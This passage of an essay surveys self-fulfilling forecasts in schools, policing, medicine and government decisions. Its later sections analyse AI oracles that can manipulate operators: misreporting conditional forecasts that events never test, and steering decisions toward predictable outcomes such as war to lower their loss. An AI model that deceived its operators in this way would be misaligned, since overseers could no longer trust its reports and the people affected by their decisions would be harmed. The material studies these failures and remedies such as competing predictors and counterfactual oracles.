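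Both forecasts in this example are correct, because the risk is 10% after the first and 30% after the second. The leak therefore lets the predictor choose between correct forecasts again, a choice that conditional forecasts had removed. With a different rival, there could be no correct forecast. Suppose a leaked warning made the rival cautious, because it had lost the advantage of surprise, so that the risk without mobilisation was 10% after a high forecast and 30% after a low one. Then no forecast of the risk without mobilisation would be correct. Boeken and colleagues note that a particular case can have a correct forecast without forecast-invariance, so a leak removes the guarantee that a correct forecast exists but does not necessarily rule one out.

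An uncertain leak has a smaller effect. If the paper leaked only half the time, a high forecast would raise the average risk without mobilisation to 20%. The second forecast, which puts that risk at 30%, would then be wrong, and only the first would be correct. But the risk would still vary between 10% and 20% with the forecast's content, so the condition would still fail.

Adding "if the paper leaks" to the list of conditions wouldn't fix this, because the rival reacts to the number in the paper, not just to the leak. The forecaster could instead condition on the rival's response, for example by giving the risk of attack if the rival calls up its reserves. That might restore separation, but it would be less useful to the government, which can't choose what the rival does.

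### The influence that remains

Even without a leak, a correct conditional forecast influences the outcome, because it informs the choice of action. In Case A, a government that reads a risk of 40% if it does nothing and 10% if it mobilises will mobilise, if it thinks the protection justifies mobilising, and the risk will be 10%. If it had wrongly read 5% and 10%, it would have done nothing and faced a risk of 40%. P(Y | A) doesn't vary with the forecast, but P(Y | do(F)) does, by 30 points. This influence on the decision is also why the operator asks for a forecast. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that conditioning on the operator's action removes the forecast's influence on the outcome of that action, but a predictor can still, by misreporting, affect which action the operator takes.

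Such a misreport can be very hard to detect, because events test only the forecast for the action the operator took. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right about every action that might follow it, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right about the actions that won't. A predictor can meet the first standard but not the second. In Case B, suppose it gives a risk of 99% without mobilisation and 95% with it. If the government acts on the lower number, it mobilises, and the risk is 95%, as forecast. The false 99% caused the decision, but nobody can check it against events, because the army mobilised. In Case A, a forecast of 40% without mobilisation and 60% with it would lead the government to reject the step that would have cut the risk to 10%. Boeken and colleagues show that an ordinary reward for accuracy can even favour such misreports.

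Conditional forecasts stop an honest predictor from choosing between outcomes, but a dishonest one can still do a lot to shape them. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help and may make things worse, because fewer people can question what was predicted for the action the operator rejected.

Checking that number requires cases in which the operator took the other action. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) provides the closest framework in machine learning for how a forecast affects an outcome through an action. Under outcome performativity, a decision about someone changes the probability of that person's outcome but not the facts on which the decision was based. A school's prediction that a pupil will drop out may lead to extra help and so change whether she graduates, but it can't change her earlier test scores. In the government's case, those facts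 are the evidence about the rival. The framework assumes that the rival doesn't alter that evidence in response to the forecaster, for instance by hiding its troops.

Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting, which aims at accuracy, from steering, which aims at a good outcome. The two can conflict, because a correct warning looks mistaken when the help it prompts works. But the same probabilities, one for each combination of facts and decision, serve both aims. A cabinet that wanted peace above all else and one that cared more about being ready could use the same conditional forecast and reach different decisions.

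To learn a predictor that serves many aims at once, Kim and Perdomo assume data in which decisions were assigned at random. A school district could come close to this by allocating tutoring places by lottery. A government can't choose at random whether to mobilise against its neighbour, so for its most serious decisions it may have to accept the predictor's untested forecast for the option it rejects.

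## Predictions told only to teachers, doctors and police

Schools, hospitals and police forces make predictions about large numbers of people, and often only the staff see them. Because less is at stake than in war, researchers can randomly choose what a teacher reads about her pupils. Such predictions offer the best evidence of how much a forecast can affect what happens when the person it concerns hasn't heard it.

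### The Oak School experiment

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment that gave teachers false forecasts about their pupils. The children at "Oak School" took a nonverbal intelligence test. Rosenthal and Jacobson told the teachers it was the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" and could detect children who were about to bloom. They then used a table of random numbers to pick about 20% of the children, and told each teacher that the ones in her class would make remarkable progress. Learning & the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* puts the number of children at 320, in grades 1 to 6.

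Eight months later the children took the test again. According to Time's *Teachers Blooming by Deception*, the named children had gained 12.22 IQ points on average and the others 8.42, a difference of 3.8 points. Among the named children, the youngest gained most, averaging 27.4 points in first grade and 16.5 in second grade.

Because the names were chosen at random, the forecasts contained no information about the children. If the named children gained more, and luck doesn't explain it, the reason must be that their teachers had read the names. The experiment therefore measures the performative effect directly, but it gives less information about what the teachers did. King and Mertens describe the usual hypothesis, which is that the teachers treated the named children differently in their manner, assignments and feedback.

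The researchers gave the names only to the teachers so that the children would not know about the predictions. But a teacher could still tell a child that great things were expected of her, so some of the children may have found out.

The main criticism is that the result depends heavily on a few young children. Claiborn (1969) traced most of the overall difference to one first-grade classroom, out of 18 classrooms in the school, where the named children gained 15.4 points more than the others. Grades 3 to 6 showed no significant gain. *Teachers' Expectations and Pupil Performance*, which reports a later experiment in ten first-grade classes, begins by noting that most attempts to replicate the original finding had failed. The psychologist Lee Jussim's chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* concludes that the effects, even taken at face value, were "weak, fragile,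 and fleeting", and that the claim that teachers' expectations can alter IQ is weakly established at best.

There is better evidence that expectations have some effect in classrooms. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur there but are typically small. The effects don't build up much across teachers or years, and may be more likely to fade. Reviews' estimates of the average effect range from about 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations, or about 1.5 to 10.5 points on a standard IQ scale.

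An average can also hide large effects on a few children. Jussim and Harber thought that powerful effects might occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. They also warned that teachers' expectations may predict results mainly because they are accurate. A teacher who expects little of a struggling pupil will often be right without having caused the failure, so a simple correlation between expectations and results exaggerates the teacher's influence. The Oak School experimenters avoided this problem by choosing the names at random.

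### Better pupils or kinder marking

A forecast can also come true because it changes how somebody measures the outcome. King and Mertens imagine a teacher who hears that a pupil will succeed. In one version, she sets the pupil harder exercises, and the pupil learns more and earns a high score. They call this substantive sensitivity, because using the prediction changes the person it is about. In the other version, she teaches the same lessons but marks the pupil's essays more generously because she expects them to be good. They call this interpretive sensitivity, because only the measurement changes.

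The wording of a forecast determines whether a teacher can fulfil it by marking generously. A teacher has a lot of freedom in deciding whether an essay is a success, but almost none in deciding whether a pupil answered 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly. A test with a fixed answer key is therefore better evidence of a change in the child than a school report, provided that whoever gives the test treats all the children alike.

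A change in the measure can still affect the person or place being measured. If a forecast leads a teacher to mark a pupil generously, and those marks get her into a more advanced class, she may learn more there, in which case the forecast will have affected her learning as well as her marks. Police records can likewise change a neighbourhood when they determine where officers go next.

### Patrols that find the crime they expect

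Police forces use software to forecast where crime will be high, and send extra patrols there. King and Mertens explain that these patrols may record more crime even if residents behave exactly as before, because officers see more of what was already happening. The forecast then comes true in the records, even if neither residents nor offenders know about it.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, east and west, have the same amount of drug dealing. Police have ten patrol cars, and each car finds five offences a month wherever it goes. If six cars start in the east and four in the west, police will record 30 offences in the east and 20 in the west. A program that divides the cars in proportion to recorded offences will send six east and four west again, so its forecast that the east will have 60% of recorded drug crime will come true every month.

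Any other split of the cars would also have persisted. If nine had started in the east, the east would have had 90% of recorded offences from then on. Each forecast would match the offences recorded afterwards, but none would show that the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of dealing. A program that sent all ten cars wherever it forecast more crime would be worse, because police would stop finding any drug crime in the west. The effect should be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

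Extra patrols can also reduce actual crime, if offenders see them and stop or go elsewhere. King and Mertens note that a forecast of high crime would then be self-defeating, provided that somebody measured crime independently of the patrols. Both effects can happen at once. If patrols deter one offence in five but double the share of offences that police record, actual crime falls by 20% while recorded crime rises by 60%.

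*Patrolling the Future* (Jiao, 2020), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, summarises Lum and Isaac's simulation of predictive software applied to drug crime in Oakland. The software would have sent disproportionately more police to neighbourhoods that already had too many. Oakland had not adopted the software, so the simulation shows how it would have allocated patrols but not how officers would have used its advice.

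Field evidence on whether such forecasts reduce crime is mixed. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood compare two experiments. In the first, patrols guided by software reduced crime more than patrols guided by human analysts, and the study's authors included developers of the software. In the second, extra attention to blocks a model had picked did not reduce property crime.

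### Chicago's list of people at risk

Saunders and colleagues studied Chicago's Strategic Subjects List. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on it, using a statistical model and the judgement of police staff to identify those likely to be involved in gun violence. The first version of the model predicted who would become a homicide victim by counting how often a person had been arrested with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of that victim.

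The department gave the names to its district commanders and let them decide what to do. In interviews across all 22 districts, commanders mostly said they told officers to visit the people on the list or to make contact if they noticed them. Saunders and colleagues also watched 48 presentations at management meetings, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to build a comparison group. Some people with high scores were left off the list, partly because staff used their own judgement and partly because some districts had more high scorers than others. Starting from 17,754 people with at least one arrest link to a homicide victim, they gave the most weight to those who resembled the people on the list. The weighted group was as informative as an unweighted group of about 273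 people.

Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to whether a person was murdered, was shot or was arrested for murder. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate adjusts for remaining differences between the groups and is based on only nine arrested people on the list and five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues tested five outcomes. If these were independent and the list affected none of them, there would still be about a 5% chance of at least one result this strong.

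If the difference is real, Saunders and colleagues think it more likely that the list led police to arrest people than that it led people to shoot. The police told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. The dates of the shootings are little help, because the records gave them for only five of the nine arrests. Four of those shootings came after the list and one came before it, so the list couldn't have caused the earlier one, though it could have led to the arrest.

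The forecast was also about who would become a victim, and the list had no measurable effect on that. It seems to have affected who was arrested, because officers found another use for the names. Fortune (2016) quotes a commentator who called the list a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list". An operator can therefore use a forecast to change people's lives without changing the probability of the predicted event.

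It is less clear that the people on the list didn't know about it. Only one of the 22 districts formally notified them, with a letter and a visit from the commander or her representative, and fewer than 5% of those listed lived there. But officers recorded at least one contact with 77% of the people on the list during the year, and some of them may have guessed the reason or heard it from the officers. People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded contact. This increase in contact did not explain the extra arrests for shootings, which fits the theory that detectives were using the names as leads.

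Jiao studied District 15, where police went to people's homes, told them they were on the list, warned them about the consequences of crime and offered to connect them with social services. Jiao compared people near the district's boundary and estimated that those eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. Jiao concluded that the programme led police to arrest more innocent people and found no evidence that it reduced crime.

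Jiao's comparison assumes that only District 15 had the programme. Saunders and colleagues report that every district received the list and that only the formal notices were limited to one district. If they are right, Jiao's comparison may have measured the effect of the home visits, or of some other difference between neighbouring districts, rather than the effect of the list. It can't show how much it mattered that people in District 15 knew about the list.

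### Patients who never hear the prognosis

A patient in a coma can't react to a forecast. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mertens imagines an unconscious patient called Chris, whose brain activity tests predict a "poor outcome", meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. His doctors withdraw life support because of this prediction, and he dies. His family may know the prognosis and have agreed to the decision, but Chris never hears the prediction.

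How much the prognosis changed outcomes depends on what would have happened if treatment had continued. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients with Chris's test results would have had a poor outcome even with treatment. Withdrawing life support raises that to 100, so acting on the prognosis adds 10 percentage points. If the test were less reliable and only 60 would have had a poor outcome, acting on the prognosis would add 40 points. In both cases the hospital's records would show a poor outcome for every patient with a poor prognosis. Mertens's example is hypothetical, and she gives no figures for how often patients die who would otherwise have recovered.

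Less drastic decisions can raise the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to reserve the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest, and its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited.

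These invented figures show why the model can look better after doing this damage. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, half have fast-growing ones, and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Survival before the model | Model's forecast | Survival after the hospital uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% (untreated) |
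| All patients | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Hospitals often judge such a model by its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't. The standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, even though a tenth of all patients die when they would otherwise have lived. It rises because the hospital, by acting on the forecasts, has made patients with poor forecasts more likely to die.

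Checking the model's calibration, which means comparing its forecast probabilities with what happened, would show that something had changed. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Staff might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it on the new results. It would then forecast 20%, the hospital would still withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The retrained model would be perfectly calibrated, but patients would be no better off. For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the common advice to monitor a model and update it when its accuracy falls.

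They also prove, for the kind of case they study, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for making treatment decisions. If using it had changed any group's outcomes, the old forecast for that group would no longer fit. A useful model can therefore look worse once doctors use it. For example, if doctors prescribe an effective drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the model gets worse at predicting who will.

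The theorem covers a simple case in which the model adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient, doctors treat everyone above a fixed threshold, and they previously treated everybody or nobody. In simulations with treatment effects that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider reasonable, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't need extreme assumptions, but the simulations don't measure how many hospitals have it. Doctors do base treatment on predicted outcomes in small cell lung cancer, where they use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook because they expect more treatment to be futile.

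### Wisconsin's warnings to schools

The strongest evidence that a forecast given only to staff may change very little comes from Wisconsin. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, including about 215,000 pupils whose later results they could check. The system sorted these pupils well by risk. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

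If the warnings worked, more of the pupils labelled high risk would get help and graduate. Perdomo and colleagues tested this using the system's cutoffs. A pupil with a predicted chance of graduating just under about 75.5% received a high-risk label, and one just above it a moderate-risk label. Pupils on either side of the cutoff were almost identical, so the label would explain a jump in graduation rates there. This method, called regression discontinuity, is close to what Oak School did with random numbers, but it uses real forecasts. It also provides the comparison between similar people that a lender's records lack.

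| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but the intervals don't show that the effect was zero. An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The results are more informative about harm. If teachers had given up on pupils labelled high-risk, graduation should have fallen on that side of the cutoff, and the interval makes a fall of much more than two points unlikely. The results apply only to pupils near the cutoff, and they compare two labels, not having a warning system with having none.

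Pupils in Wisconsin may not have known their predicted risk of dropping out. The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) says schools received a list twice a year with a green, yellow or red label beside each pupil's name. School administrators could also look up the scores online. One former pupil told The Markup that her schools had "likely" considered her high risk, which suggests that nobody had told her. But teachers and counsellors were free to tell pupils, and nobody seems to have measured how often they did.

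It is also unclear what schools did with the labels. The state's guide recommended starting with high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what help pupils received. About two thirds of districts used the system regularly. Perdomo and colleagues left out districts that never logged on, and found no sign that differences in how often the others logged on explained the weak result.

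Randomised trials elsewhere had similar results. In one that Perdomo and colleagues summarise, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states received an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure also fell in this trial. Both summaries can be right, because a pupil can pass one more course and still have a low average. The results were also similar in a second trial, which covered 41 schools over two years.

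The contrast with the coma patient has more to do with what readers of the forecast do than with secrecy, since most Wisconsin pupils probably knew no more about their forecasts than Chris did about his. Chris's doctors withdrew life support because of the prognosis, and he died as a result. In Chicago, officers made more contact with the people on the list, but contact alone didn't protect them from being shot. In Wisconsin, a red label may have led to tutoring in one school and no action in another.

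Better forecasts would not necessarily have helped Wisconsin's pupils. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the state could have directed help just as effectively using information about schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Staff there could tell without a secret forecast that many of their pupils were at risk, and the forecast did not give them more money or teachers.

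## Influence without intent, and a predictor rewarded for accuracy

In the example of the hospital that withheld radiotherapy, a model fitted to past records shortened patients' lives because doctors acted on its forecasts. Nothing in the model selected forecasts for their effects, so a forecast can change an outcome without the predictor intending it. Showing forecasts only to the operator is meant to prevent this influence. Much of the writing on oracle AI is more concerned that a predictor could have a motive to choose forecasts for their effects.

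### Whether a predictor needs a motive to do harm

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing that answer, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. They think most of the danger comes from consequence-aware oracles. A blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has only one right answer to find and nothing to gain by steering events. An aware oracle rewarded for accuracy can also do better by making the world easier to predict. This worries Rubi and Johannes because human life is chaotic, and the most predictable futures may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile machine.

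The motive is probably the worse problem, because it pushes outcomes in the same direction every time and a more capable predictor would find more effective ways to act on it. Accidental influence has no consistent direction, so it will sometimes help and sometimes harm, and a blind predictor doesn't get better at causing harm as it gets better at forecasting.

But a blind predictor can still start a war. In Case B, the government mobilises if the forecast is 25% or more, and mobilising raises the risk of attack from 10% to 95%. Suppose developers retrain the predictor over many similar crises, each time setting its forecast to the rate of attacks that followed the previous forecast. If the first forecast is 20%, the army doesn't mobilise, attacks follow 10% of the time, and the forecast settles at 10%. If the first forecast is 30%, the army mobilises and the forecast settles at 95%. Oesterheld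 and colleagues think this kind of training could be safer, because it leads to honest forecasts and doesn't select among them for any goal. They also point out that the result depends on accidents such as the starting point, as it does here.

Rubi and Johannes concede something similar. A sophisticated blind oracle might predict a world containing a copy of itself, which predicts another copy, and so on until it reaches an answer that confirms itself. Nobody would know in advance which answer it would reach. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a purely predictive AI could lead people into strategies they would not otherwise have thought of, if predictions of strange outcomes confirmed themselves more reliably than predictions of ordinary ones. According to the post, it is very hard to tell whether they would.

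So removing the motive removes a systematic pressure towards bad outcomes, but the forecast can still have bad effects.

### Why a reward for accuracy can favour war

Now suppose the predictor in Case B does foresee its effect, and the government scores its forecasts by squared error. The outcome is 1 if there is an attack and 0 if there isn't. The predictor's loss is the squared difference between the outcome and its forecast, so a lower loss is better.

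If the predictor forecasts 10%, the army stays in barracks. The loss is 0.81 in the 10% of cases with an attack and 0.01 in the rest, which averages 0.09. If it forecasts 95%, the army mobilises. The loss is 0.0025 in the 95% of cases with an attack and 0.9025 in the rest, which averages 0.0475. Each forecast matches the resulting probability of an attack, but the one that leads to war has little more than half the expected loss. No other forecast does better, so a predictor that minimises its loss will forecast 95%.

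Boeken and colleagues give the formula that explains this. If the forecast is f and the resulting probability of the event is p, then

expected loss = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when p is 50%. If the forecast can't affect the event, the predictor can reduce only the first term, and it gets the best score on average by honestly reporting f = p. A scoring rule with this property, such as squared error, is called proper. In Case B the predictor can also reduce the second term, by making war nearly certain.

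This gives the predictor a reason to prefer predictable outcomes, whether peaceful or not. If mobilising raised the risk only to 80%, the forecast of war would have an expected loss of 0.16, and the predictor would do better by forecasting 10%, which would make peace likely. The two forecasts have the same expected loss when mobilising raises the risk to 90%, because war is then as predictable as peace would be under the 10% forecast.

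Keeping the forecast secret doesn't change any of these numbers, because they are calculated from the forecast, the cabinet's response to it and the rival's response to the troops. Secrecy removes the predictor's incentive to manipulate the public, but the predictor still has an incentive to manipulate the operator as long as the operator's decision affects the event.

The motive can also favour forecasts that are wrong. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care. Nine in ten of these patients then die, and the expected loss is 0.13. Any higher forecast would save most of them, but its expected loss would be more than 0.41, because the predictor would have forecast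 a high risk for patients who mostly lived. In Case A, where mobilising deters the rival, the motive happens to help the government, because the best-scoring forecast is 25%, just high enough to make the army mobilise.

### Where the motive could come from

Ordinary training doesn't obviously produce a predictor like this. The developer compares forecasts with outcomes that have already happened, so a forecast gets no credit for changing one. Hudson lists four ways the behaviour could still arise. A model may search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, because it was designed to or learned to. Developers or market competition may select the models that score best. A model trained only on historical data may later maximise its score in a setting where it can influence the outcome. Finally, developers may build powerful models without using the usual method of gradually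 correcting errors.

Selection among models could have this effect even if no model represents its own influence. Suppose a ministry tries 100 models in situations like Case B and keeps the ten with the lowest loss. Some models will, by chance, be alarmist. Their forecasts lead to mobilisation and then war, so these models score better than the calm ones. The ministry keeps them, and its next forecasts are as alarmist as if a predictor had planned them. So the distinction between influence and motive is less sharp than the labels "blind" and "aware" suggest.

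A developer can't use historical data to tell an oracle that will ignore its influence from one that will exploit it. Both can fit the data equally well, because it includes no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle blind to every kind of influence is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. They find it plausible that many training methods produce an oracle that considers each prediction in isolation, which would at least stop it from using one answer to make later questions easier.

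### How far the best-scoring forecast strays from the truth

The best-scoring forecast was correct in Case B, but it is usually wrong when a forecast influences the event smoothly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a simple model in which the probability of an event drifts towards the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 80% is correct, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. Chan's formula then gives a best-scoring forecast of 95%, although the true probability after that forecast is only 83.75%.

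This happens because small exaggerations carry only a small penalty. Raising the forecast from 80% to 81% raises the true probability to 80.25%. The predictor loses about 0.00006 points for the added inaccuracy but gains about 0.0015 because the event becomes slightly more predictable. Further exaggeration improves its score until the forecast reaches 95%.

Chan finds that the best-scoring forecast can also be too cautious. This happens when an extreme forecast makes the result less predictable, for example when a candidate's supporters stay home because they saw a forecast that she was certain to win. An operator who doesn't know which kind of influence a forecast has can't correct the distortion just by adjusting the number up or down.

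Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the influence is smooth and otherwise typical, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct, even when only one correct forecast exists. In their newspaper example, a forecast of a bank run would be correct at 10%, 60% or 90%, but a forecast of 100% scores best under squared error. Forecasting 100% raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the correct forecasts of 10% and 90%.

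They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated rules for how the forecast changes the probabilities. The best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. In a quarter of cases, it differed by more than about 0.14. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real forecasts resemble them.

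For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the operator likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast influences the event. But the rewards become very uneven. A human forecaster might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The assumed limit on the forecast's influence fails if a cabinet acts when the forecast crosses a threshold.

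Chan also considers audits, in which the operator investigates whether the predictor reported honestly and penalises it if it didn't. In the example above, an expected penalty equal to the square of the exaggeration would lower the best-scoring forecast from 95% to 85%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 80%, but it never reaches 80% while the operator also rewards accuracy. If the operator instead pays a fixed salary and relies on the audit alone, honesty is optimal. This could work for a human expert, but Chan doesn't see how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The audit also assumes that the operator can tell roughly how far the forecast was from the truth.

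### The number that events never test

Only one conditional forecast is correct in Case B, but a reward for accuracy gives the predictor a reason to lie about the action it doesn't want the government to take.

Suppose the government takes whichever action has the lower stated risk. An honest predictor's forecasts keep the army in barracks, and its expected loss is 0.09. If a predictor instead reports the true 95% risk with mobilisation but a false 97% without it, the government mobilises the army. Only the 95% forecast can then be checked against what happens, so the predictor's expected loss is 0.0475.

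Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. In their example, as both Hudson and Boeken et al. retell it, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The decision-maker will take whichever looks more likely to succeed. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.25. If the predictor claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19.

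Their theorem concerns symmetric scoring rules, which measure accuracy regardless of which outcomes the decision-maker wants. No such rule can make honesty always optimal for a single predictor while also letting the decision-maker always take the action he prefers. In Hudson's intensive care unit, for instance, a predictor could truthfully report that the risk without extra care is 90% and falsely report that the risk with it is even higher. The unit would then withhold the extra care, and the predictor's expected loss would be 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get for honesty.

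A predictor can have reasons to lie besides predictability. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that is choosing between solar and wind power and pays experts for improving on its current forecasts. Those forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company will choose solar, the worse option, and pay her for improving the solar forecast.

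Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the single best policy for every action only if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. The scoring rule must also divide each score by the probability of choosing that action, which gives unlikely actions more weight. Suppose the government in Case B follows the forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. The score for the unlikely action is then multiplied by 100, so the forecasts for both actions contribute fully to the expected loss. That loss is now about 0.14 for honest forecasts and about 0.89 for the false 97% forecast.

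The drawback is that, in one crisis out of a hundred, the government must mobilise against its own judgement and accept a 95% risk of war. Hudson doubts that people could commit to choosing sufficiently bad actions at random, or that they would know the exact probabilities the score requires. Making the bad choice rarer doesn't solve the problem for a machine predictor either, because the predictor would need correspondingly more training data to learn from those cases.

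Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem. They assume that the forecast affects the outcome only through the operator's action, so a correct conditional forecast exists. If nothing restricts how the operator responds to forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule makes correct reports optimal in every case, except trivial rules such as a constant payment. The proof uses an operator who responds to any nearly correct forecast by choosing an action whose result is hard to predict. The predictor can then score better by misreporting even the risk of the action the operator takes. Few real operators would behave this way, so restricting the operator's behaviour is one way around the theorem.

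### Paying for results, or for beating a rival

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One assumes that the operator takes the action with the best expected result according to the forecast, and rewards the predictor according to that result. Suppose the government in Case B gives the predictor 1 for peace and 0 for war. An honest forecast earns 0.9 on average, and the lie that leads to mobilisation earns 0.05. But forecasting a 20% chance of war without mobilisation would earn as much as forecasting the true 10%, because the government would keep its troops in barracks either way. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that the predictor never gains by steering the operator to a worse action. Here the expected rewards from the two actions differ by 0.85, so a bonus of at most 0.5 is small enough.

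Chen and colleagues similarly propose asking an expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast and paying her so that her interests match the decision-maker's. Neither scheme requires random choices, but the operator must say how good each outcome is, which Hudson considers very hard for complicated decisions. A predictor might also profit by changing what the operator wants or reports. Payment for results gives the oracle a stake in what happens, and Rubi and Johannes note that people turned to oracles partly to avoid having to give an AI the right goals.

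The other remedy is to score only inaccuracy, the (p − f)² in the formula, and ignore how unpredictable the event was. In Case B, the forecasts of 10% and 95% would then both have an expected loss of zero, so the predictor would no longer gain by causing or preventing a war. With conditional forecasts, the false 97% would also score the same as an honest forecast, since nobody tests it. The operator must also estimate p. For a yes-or-no event, Boeken and colleagues' method needs at least two comparable cases for each action, which a hospital can easily supply but a government facing a single crisis can't.

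Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than its rivals. With two predictors, any gain in one's score is an equal loss in the other's. Making the world more predictable improves both predictors' accuracy equally, so it raises neither one's score.

This protects the government in Case B. Suppose that for each action it believes whichever predictor reports the lower risk. If one predictor falsely reports 97% for staying in barracks and the other truthfully reports 10%, the government believes the 10% and doesn't mobilise. That tests the false forecast, and the predictor that gave it has an expected loss about 0.76 higher than its rival's. If both report 97%, the government mobilises and they tie, but either could have gained about 0.76 by reporting 10%. Hudson proves that the operator takes the best action in any equilibrium, meaning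 any case where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If both predictors wrongly believed that staying in barracks carried a 97% risk, competition would not expose the mistake. A government might also refuse to rely on the more optimistic forecast when its advisers disagree about a war. Hudson shows that averaging two predictors' forecasts also works if the operator's preferences meet a standard condition of rationality. In experiments in a toy environment, training models to compete improved both their accuracy and the operator's results, and it could remove manipulative behaviour that they had already learned. An operator could use this method without publishing anything, but secrecy alone would not have the same effect.

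### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by earning rewards only for answers that no human reads. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works using a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so the operator can read every real answer.

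The original design depends on nobody getting the answer some other way. If the operator asks a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, the first may predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem between companies. If two AI companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle forecasts a world in which its own answer goes unread but people read its rival's. Each then has to predict the other's forecast, and the only stable result is a forecast that confirms itself.

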